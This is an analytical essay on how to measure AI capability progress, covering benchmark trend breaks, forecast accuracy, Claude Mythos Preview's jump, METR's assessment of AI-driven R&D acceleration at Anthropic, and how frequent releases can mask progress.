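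With many releases, one will probably look special by chance. Thirteen reasoning models set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026. Suppose each had a 5% chance of appearing unusually far above the trend through measurement error alone. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. If every score had an independent error as large as GPT-5.5 Pro's, we would expect the largest overestimate among the thirteen to be about 3 points, or two and a half months of progress. People usually also pick the most dramatic benchmark after seeing the results, which gives chance more opportunities to produce an outlier. The largest jump out of many is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

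A company can also produce a real jump with an unusually large training run. Suppose it normally triples its computing power every year, which adds 10 index points, and better methods add another 5. One year it multiplies its computing power by nine, which is two years' growth at once. Its model gains 25 points instead of 15, putting it eight months ahead of the trend. If the company can't afford any increase the next year, it gains only the 5 points from better methods, and its next model is back on the old trend.

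### Surprise against written forecasts

Another way to judge an advance is to compare it with forecasts written beforehand. A useful forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, so the percentile where the actual result falls shows how surprising it was. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, results should land above the 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned such forecasts in 2021 from the forecasting platform Hypermind. They covered four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022. The score on that day was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the 90% intervals. The score on a video recognition benchmark was slightly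 above the forecast, and the score on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images was below it.

Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on MATH, and Google published the result on the date the forecasts were for. If the forecasts had been for one day earlier, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecasters would have been too optimistic, even though Minerva would have been just as good at mathematics.

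The next year's results show how much surprise depends on who is forecasting. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored forecasts for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own. The record on MATH had risen to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at his 66th, so neither was surprising relative to his forecasts. But the MMLU result was far outside the distribution from Hypermind's forecasters, although they had an extra month of information. In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong general records initially put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%. They had overlooked Minerva, so they gave little chance to a score only slightly above one that a model had already reached.

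Some forecasters also have private information. One participant in these contests withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months. Forecasters can also avoid surprise by being vague, since someone who thinks any score from 10% to 90% is equally likely will rarely see a result outside that range.

Later forecasters expected more progress. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey whose respondents expected that during 2025 AI would close most of its gap with the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. By the time of the interim review, OpenAI's o4-mini had already passed the median human expert on the five tasks tested, when given a total of 32 hours. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, so late respondents knew about a major advance that earlier ones didn't.

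Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in mid-January. The author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing five harder ones. By August 13, AI had completed *Pokémon* games and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel. A publishable mathematics paper was borderline, because AI had produced the mathematics but perhaps couldn't explain it well enough. Planning a wedding from start to finish was still far off.

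The author estimates that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Counting the milestones gives a similar result. The probabilities assigned to the ten milestones add up to five expected successes by December, so a steady pace would have produced about three by mid-August. There were four, including the doubtful cases. One extra success out of ten is weak evidence of unusual progress, and the author also notes that the tasks were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

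An advance can be large when measured in years of progress without being surprising. Intercontinental missiles brought a jump in speed equal to about 500 years of progress, but Grace thinks that someone watching both rockets and aeroplanes could have foreseen it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and any missile with enough range to cross the Atlantic had to be much faster than an aeroplane.

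### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article published soon afterwards, takes its headline figure from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic had fitted one straight line to its models before Opus 4.6 and another to Opus 4.6 and later models. The index rose by 15.7 points a year on the earlier line and 67.4 on the later one, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months of progress at the later rate therefore equal 8.6 months at the earlier one.

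The advance looks smaller when measured by the scores themselves. The article estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That 8-point gain is about six months of progress at the earlier rate, and the article acknowledges the mismatch. One possible reason is that a fitted line needn't pass through Opus 4.6's actual score.

Anthropic gave a more useful comparison when it released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. It drew a single line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The table subtracts the two months between releases from the first two estimates, so all three show how early the model was.

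| Method | Earlier rate | How early Mythos Preview was |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two fitted slopes | 15.7 points a year | 6.6 months |
| Scores read off the chart | 15.7 points a year | about 4 months |
| Distance above a line through eight models | 13.6 points a year | 5.1 months |

The last method is the most reliable of the three because it uses the whole earlier trend rather than a slope fitted to a very short period. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the same line, so a gap of 5.8 points was large by comparison.

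In the system card reporting Mythos Preview's test results, Anthropic discussed the uncertainty in the model's score on the AECI, an index built from benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, and few were at its level. To estimate the error, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's error bars were quite large. The company's greatest concern was that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look better or worse. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

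Others replied that Mythos Preview was on trend on the public index. Epoch AI had not published a score for it, so Naam converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale. Todd cites an estimate of about 161 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and says even this is probably slightly too high. He suspects the two indexes disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. But a reader replied that both charts use Anthropic's data, and that Naam converted it only to include models from OpenAI and Google.

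If the reader is right, the reply doesn't refute Anthropic's chart, because a conversion that changes only the zero and the unit leaves the jump over earlier Claude models just as large. The reply compares the new score with the industry's frontier instead of with earlier Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 on the public index in early March, and at 14 points a year the frontier should have reached about 159.8 by April 7. A score of 161 was therefore about one month early for the industry, well within the error. Some of the jump on Anthropic's chart was the company catching up with its competitors, since in November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 3 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was six days older.

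The jump in ability was larger for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

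The evidence was less clear for finding new flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

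METR's time horizon offers another check. Todd calculated that if the AECI was right, Mythos Preview should have an 80% horizon of around six hours, up from one hour for Opus 4.6, which he equated with six months of progress in two. METR later put the horizon at about four hours. That is two doublings instead of about 2.6, or four and a half months of progress in two by Todd's reckoning, so the model was two and a half months early.

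Size could plausibly explain much of what remains. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which led Todd to suggest that it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes Mythos Preview's position above the trend to its size, and adds that Anthropic probably waited longer than usual before evaluating it. Opus 4.7 was back on the trend, which fits this explanation.

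It is harder to show that the training run was unusually large. An outside estimate put it at around 10²⁷ operations, which would be roughly in line with the industry's long-term growth in computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* acknowledges that reliable figures for recent models are hard to find. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, which it wouldn't describe publicly. Size may still have contributed, because the research may have been what made a larger model worthwhile.

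Forecasts give only a rough idea of how surprising Mythos Preview was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits that its author, who had recently speculated about the pace of AI development, completely failed to anticipate the jump. Planned Obsolescence later scored a set of forecasts made in January, but the forecaster already considered the one for time horizons too low by early March, a month before Anthropic announced the model. Anyone still using that forecast in April would have counted progress made before Mythos Preview as part of the surprise.

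## How to test whether the pace itself has changed

Claude Mythos Preview arrived several months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, but we can't tell from one model whether later models will also improve faster. After a jump, progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, whereas an acceleration raises the rate itself, so the gap above the old trend keeps growing. The table below shows two versions of an index that had been rising by 10 points a year. One jumps by 5 points after year 2, and the other speeds up to 15 points a year.

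| Year | Old trend | Jump | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 135 | 135 |
| 4 | 140 | 145 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 155 | 165 |

The jump and the acceleration look identical in year 3, so anyone who announces an acceleration then is guessing. They separate in year 4, and by year 5 the jump still amounts to six months of progress, while the acceleration has reached 18 months.

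### One line or two

The usual test compares two descriptions of the same scores. One is a straight line, a + bt, where t is time. The other is a pair of straight lines that meet at a break date T:

score = a + bt + c × max(t − T, 0)

Before T, the last term is zero and the score rises by b a year, and after T it rises by b + c a year. Researchers choose the numbers that minimise the total squared distance between the fitted scores and the actual ones. By this measure, two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero gives back the single line. They will nearly always fit a little better, even if the pace never changed, because the bend can match some of the noise.

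An information criterion decides whether the improvement justifies the extra numbers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common choice:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, S is the total squared error and k is the number of fitted values. The description with the lower BIC is the better choice. A single line has two fitted values and a pair of lines has four, so the pair has an extra penalty of 2 ln n. Suppose there are 20 models, and the second line cuts the squared error from 100 to 80. The smaller error lowers the BIC by 20 × ln(100/80), or 4.5, but the extra penalty raises it by 6.0, so the single line has the lower BIC. With 40 models and the same 20% reduction in error, the BIC falls by 8.9 and the extra penalty is 7.4, so the pair has the lower BIC. With eight models, the second line would have to remove 41% of the squared error for the pair to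 have the lower BIC.

Choosing the break date after seeing the data weakens the result further. As with picking the largest jump out of many releases, each extra date a researcher tries makes it more likely that a bend will appear by chance. BIC counts the date as a single fitted number, which can be too small a penalty for searching over many dates.

METR's time horizons show how hard it is to tell from a short series whether the pace has changed. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points. Tomas Korenblit, commenting on another analysis of the horizons, fitted two lines with a break in early 2024, and the later line was more than seven times as steep as the earlier one. Yet when he weighted the different fits by how well they predicted, the two-line fit got only 64% of the weight, and he called the result "a lean,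 not a clear win".

The newest scores also strongly influence the later slope, and they are often the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be far above METR's trend, but its confidence interval was very wide, and Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell a real acceleration from a statistical artefact.

A recent jump in scores can also look like an acceleration. If the trend lines before and after time T have to meet, the second line can reach the higher scores only by being steeper. To guard against this, a researcher also needs to fit a model in which the line shifts up at T but keeps its old slope.

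### The break in 2024

Epoch AI tested its own index for a break in trend using data up to December 2025. The best fit placed the break in April 2024, when the frontier's rise sped up by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. It links both to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

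The later pace is much better established than the earlier one. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024, a rise of about 4 points a year. But the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. The rise would be 11 points a year if its score were at the lower end, and 2.5 if it were at the upper end. If we estimated the earlier pace from these two models alone, a later pace of 15 points a year could be anywhere from 35% faster to six times as fast. Using more models reduces the error, but most scores from that period have similarly wide intervals.

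April also looks too early for reasoning models to be the cause, since OpenAI released the first ones in September. This may be because the fit requires its two lines to meet, so it can't include a jump. On Epoch AI's figures, non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14, and o1-mini started about 5 points above the non-reasoning trend. Extended back from September, the two trend lines converge by 8 points a year and cross about eight months earlier, in January 2024. A fit without jumps therefore has to put the bend before the release of the models that produced it.

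*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a broader study published by Epoch AI in April 2026, compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third joined two lines at a break if the break improved the BIC. The other five bent upward gradually, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

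Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, starting with June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far its forecasts were from the scores of the following six months. Then it added one observation and repeated this. A curve with too many adjustable numbers tends to follow the noise in the old data and forecast badly, so this method penalises needless complexity without a formula like BIC. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve did best.

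Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines described all three best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. This suggests that 2024 brought both a jump and an acceleration. Several upward-bending curves forecast about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. A steeper straight line and a hyperbola can look almost the same over two years but imply very different levels five years later.

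A break in the trend also can't show which change caused it, because companies made several within a few months. They began training models to write out their reasoning, used much more reinforcement learning and let models do more computing per answer.

The single straight line fitted best on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real change in pace.

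### Whether the tests changed instead

A change in the tests could also produce a break. If newer benchmarks were narrower and the fitted discrimination didn't fully correct for this, the index would bend upward in 2024 without any change in the models' pace.

METR's chart could have bent at about the same time for a related reason. Early models' horizons depend largely on the shortest tasks, and later models' horizons on the longer ones. Lee gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1.

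Most of the rise in horizon from GPT-4 to o1 is between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that a small improvement in ability lengthens the horizon a great deal. The two breaks in 2024 could therefore both come from how people built the tests. They also describe many of the same models, so they may be weaker confirmation of each other than they appear.

Growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have if this effect caused the whole bend in METR's chart. *METR Time Horizons* put growth in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR's November update gives a similar rate for models with horizons of around a working week. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the artefact could have returned in another form, but the range from 2 to 30 minutes can't explain the whole bend on its own.

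The most informative experiment for the index would be to give every important model since 2022 the same large set of questions, spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty. Researchers could then use models well above and well below each question's difficulty to estimate its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A real acceleration should appear on that fixed set, while an artefact should appear only where newer benchmarks take over from older ones.

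Epoch AI's mathematics index is a partial test, because it uses results on individual questions but still joins benchmarks from different years. It showed acceleration, but WeirdML V2 did not. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so a changing mix of benchmarks can't distort its trend. Its result fits the artefact explanation, but it is also what we would expect if reinforcement learning mainly sped up progress on the kinds of task that companies trained for.

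Revenue could provide useful evidence beyond test results. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

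Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Progress in record benchmark scores can speed up in the same way. If the leading company improves by 6 points a year and a rival 10 points behind improves by 14, the record starts rising faster after 15 months, when the rival takes the lead.

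At least part of the change in 2024 was real. OpenAI's o1 clearly beat GPT-4o on the same tests, so a switch to newer benchmarks can't explain the difference between them. This comparison is better evidence for a jump in ability than for faster progress afterwards, because any estimate of how much faster models improved still depends on how the scale spaces levels of ability.

Even a real acceleration may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Suppose a company triples its total computing every year. If it raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% in one year, the computing used for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. If the share is already 50%, that computing can grow at most sixfold in a year, and after that only as fast as the total.

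### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Outsiders can normally fit trends only to the models that companies release. In 2026 Anthropic also let METR examine its unreleased models. METR investigated from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research and development (R&D), and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

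The evidence METR could see included benchmark scores for internal models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to a summary by Mowshowitz. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

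In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

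The main public result comes from the AECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also gave an overall judgement that drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a German reprint of METR's report by uncutnews.ch. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some disagreement remained within the team.

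METR tried a range of reasonable choices in the analysis. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR changed the statistical method and the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.) Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the results varied more widely than the published interval. Both can be true if most choices give similar results and a few give extreme ones. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the overall uncertainty.

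### Jump, catching up or acceleration

Among released models, a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, can explain much of Anthropic's result. Mowshowitz considered that a valid reading of the public data, though he doubted it. The unreleased models provide a test, because if there was only a jump, they should improve at the old pace after it, as in year 4 of the table above.

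The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had scores for three of the new models, which finished training between July and October. Their scores continued to rise further above the old trend. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

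Toby Ord still thinks a jump explains much of the rise. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and if we allow for a one-off gain from its size, the remaining pace is only 1.4 times the old one. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. METR's estimate then implies 28.5 points in the year after October 2025. Ord's estimate implies 21 points from the faster pace, which leaves 7.5 for the jump, a little more than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's earlier line. One year of scores can't separate these explanations well, but another year of scores from models without a similar increase in size would.

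Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Anthropic left METR's main reason for its conclusion out of the public version, and that the test scores are only the main reason that remains. He may be right, but readers of that version can't check.

METR also found that Anthropic's acceleration looked smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough comparison for released models. The first period below runs from the release of Claude 3 Opus to that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second runs from then to the release of Claude Fable 5.

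| Period | Anthropic's best model | Best model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 points a year | 14.8 points a year |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 points a year | 18.0 points a year |
| Later pace divided by earlier pace | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Anthropic held the record at the start, was 3 points behind by September 2025 and had regained it by June 2026. Its earlier pace was slow compared with the industry's, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison. METR likewise warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. As another possible explanation, METR suggests that competitors had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

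The calculation also depends heavily on its end date. No model had beaten Fable 5's score by July 24, when Anthropic released Opus 5. If we extend the second period to that date, the ratios fall to 1.5 for Anthropic and 1.0 for the industry. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli analysed public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding and ended up convinced by it. Anthropic's progress seems likely to have sped up, but the public evidence for an equally large acceleration across the industry is much weaker.

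### The share due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but compute growing at a constant rate should produce roughly steady progress on the index. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but METR doubted they could explain why it continued.

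METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR described the 80% share as very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

The timing fits the estimate, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic says that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. But timing alone can't establish the cause, because Anthropic's methods, data and staff were also changing.

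In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. Suppose AI speeds up 12-fold the tasks that used to take 55% of a project's time, while the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The project then takes about half as long, so the estimate of 12 could be accurate even if the company's pace had only doubled.

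METR's finding may apply only to tasks that are easy to check, because the AECI contains mostly such tasks. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's agents suggests slower progress in real work. The AECI may also understate progress. METR pointed out that Claude's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even though AI was by then solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some growth rates had also risen further in recent months, which would make an average over the whole year too low for October.

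Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by then. In August, Anthropic estimated that the speedup was less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It based that decision partly on what it expects from its next models. The benchmark scores alone could not have shown whether the threshold had been crossed, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two.

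## Why frequent releases can make progress look smoother than it is

Most people judge progress by trying a new model and comparing it with the last one they used. The difference they see depends on both how fast AI is improving and how long ago the older model came out. Researchers can instead fit a trend line to scores, whether companies release models often or rarely.

### The size of a step

The argument that frequent releases hide progress assumes that people judge a model against the one before it, that companies release models more often than they used to, and that people don't notice a difference until it reaches a certain size. If all three are true, the same yearly progress can arrive in steps too small to notice.

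Suppose AI improves by 12 units a year, and people notice only differences of 5 units or more. A company that releases a model every two years gives its customers one step of 24 units, which they notice. A company that releases one every two months reaches the same level over those two years in twelve steps of 2 units, and its customers don't notice any of them.

The step from one release to the next can shrink even while progress speeds up, because its size is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between releases. If the pace doubled from 12 to 24 units a year while the interval fell from two years to two months, each step would shrink from 24 units to 4.

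Random errors in the scores make small steps even harder to see. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 units, a step of 24 is still obvious, but with steps of 2, the new model will score below the old one about 24% of the time. About three of the twelve releases will then look like steps backwards.

The thirteen reasoning models that set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026 were released about seven weeks apart on average. The frontier rose by 14 points a year, so a typical record beat the previous one by about 2 points, which is less than the 6-point width of the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

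Competition shortens the time between releases even if no company speeds up. If four companies each release a model every eight months and the releases are evenly spaced, a new one comes out every two months. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that people tend to compare a new model with the best alternative already available, and that rivals were releasing record-setting models almost every month by August 2025. The evidence that people make this comparison is mostly press coverage rather than experiments, so that claim is less certain than the one about release dates.

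### Abilities with no date of arrival

Progress can also look smoother when a company first releases a weak version of an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at some job 5% of the time, and the next five releases, two months apart, raise this to 15%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who counts the first success will say the ability arrived ten months earlier than someone who waits for 90% reliability. If the company had released only the last of these models, both would give the same date.

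According to Obsolete, ChatGPT became popular in late 2022 because it could follow instructions without needing examples. A version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-001 could already do this in 2021, but few people outside the field had noticed.

Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a newer version of it in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced the model. Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also completed an easier simulation, The Last Ones, in six of ten. The model's name had not changed, so a chart with one point per named model would either miss the improvement or date it to April. People could also disagree about whether a 30% success rate shows that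 the model has the ability.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Many people had expected another leap, but in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport found the model slightly better than earlier ones for some uses and worse for others. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". More than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

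Newport attributed the small step to a change in how companies improved their models. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI trained larger models on more text. When that approach began to produce smaller gains, companies turned to training their existing models further after pretraining, which improved narrower skills.

The main reply is that people had already received most of the improvement in models with other names. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI should probably have given the name GPT-5 to o1, the reasoning model it announced in September 2024, and o3 then took the same approach further. Obsolete makes a similar case for o3, which OpenAI announced that December.

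Ho and colleagues' estimated capability scores support this reply. GPT-4 scored 1.60, o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so about 87% of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had happened by o3. In a later study of acceleration, Epoch AI also dates the jump to the arrival of reasoning models. The exact share depends on the index's assumed curve, but someone switching to GPT-5 from o3 would have noticed much less change than someone switching from GPT-4o, which scored 1.77.

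Whether GPT-5 looks like a slowdown depends on which date we use for o3. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was 0.14 units, or about three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI made o3 generally available in April 2025, a little under four months before GPT-5, which puts GPT-5 close to the trend. But if we count from o3's announcement in December 2024, OpenAI took almost eight months to make about three months of progress. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* also judged GPT-5 to be on trend and not a step change. It attributed the feeling of slower progress to frequent releases with smaller steps between them.

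OpenAI's choice of name made the disappointment worse. Understanding AI notes that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a major advance, whereas OpenAI used the name GPT-5 mainly to relaunch ChatGPT as a simpler product. Users no longer had to choose a model, because the system sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Some may therefore have judged GPT-5 without seeing much of its best work.

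The frequency of releases doesn't refute Newport's point about narrower gains. His larger suggestion, that AI might be about as good as it would get for a while, was wrong. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and 15 months later METR found that the best models could finish tasks about a working week long. But those models still did poorly on tasks that depend on judgement, so Newport was partly right about where the gains would come.

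### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

*New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named MMLU, which was already saturated, and HumanEval, a programming test. GPT-3 solved none of HumanEval's problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points because only 33 points were left. But the failure rate fell by 67% from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 80% from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the second gain is larger by that measure.

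Epoch AI tried to compare the models more fairly by using different benchmarks for each period. It looked for tests that AI researchers cited widely at the time and that the earlier model struggled with, then measured the gain in percentage points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both made large gains on the tests from their own periods.

This method can show that GPT-5 was a large advance, but not that it was as large as GPT-4. If researchers always pick a test on which the old model scores about 5% and the new one about 85%, every generation will appear to gain 80 points, however much the models improved. Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of benchmarks was subjective and that percentage points are an imperfect measure. It also couldn't find scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used later versions, one of them more than a year newer. That probably makes the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5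 look too small.

Epoch AI reports that METR's time horizon, which puts the models on one scale, grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Once we allow for the time between releases, the smaller second multiple does not look like a slowdown.

| Step | Time between releases | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36-fold | 5.2 | 6.6 |
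| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25-fold | 4.6 | 6.2 |

These figures show a slightly faster pace in the second period, but the difference is too small to count as an acceleration, especially since GPT-3's horizon was only nine seconds and comes from very short tasks. The figures may also overstate progress in the second period. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, and more than half of the doublings from there to GPT-5 were below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a great deal. The table is still good evidence against the sharp slowdown that headlines about GPT-5 suggested.

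### OpenAI's reasons for releasing in steps

OpenAI has defended frequent releases mainly for safety reasons. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* favours a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, over a sudden one. A gradual transition would give the public and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. The company would also learn from how people used each model.

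In a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP (2024), a speaker from OpenAI said that the company used to be able to release a major update every couple of years, but that it would probably have to release in smaller steps as models became more capable. The speaker said it wasn't yet obvious how to do this.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company cites its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of the older view. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. He considers GPT-2's staged release an early example of the incremental approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

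If people don't notice small steps, this policy could undermine its own purpose. Obsolete calls this a boiling frog situation, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete reports that policymakers in Washington were also coming to see GPT-5 as a failure. But people can adapt to a technology without being impressed by it. A programmer who switches to each new model learns what it can do, even if no single release seems important.

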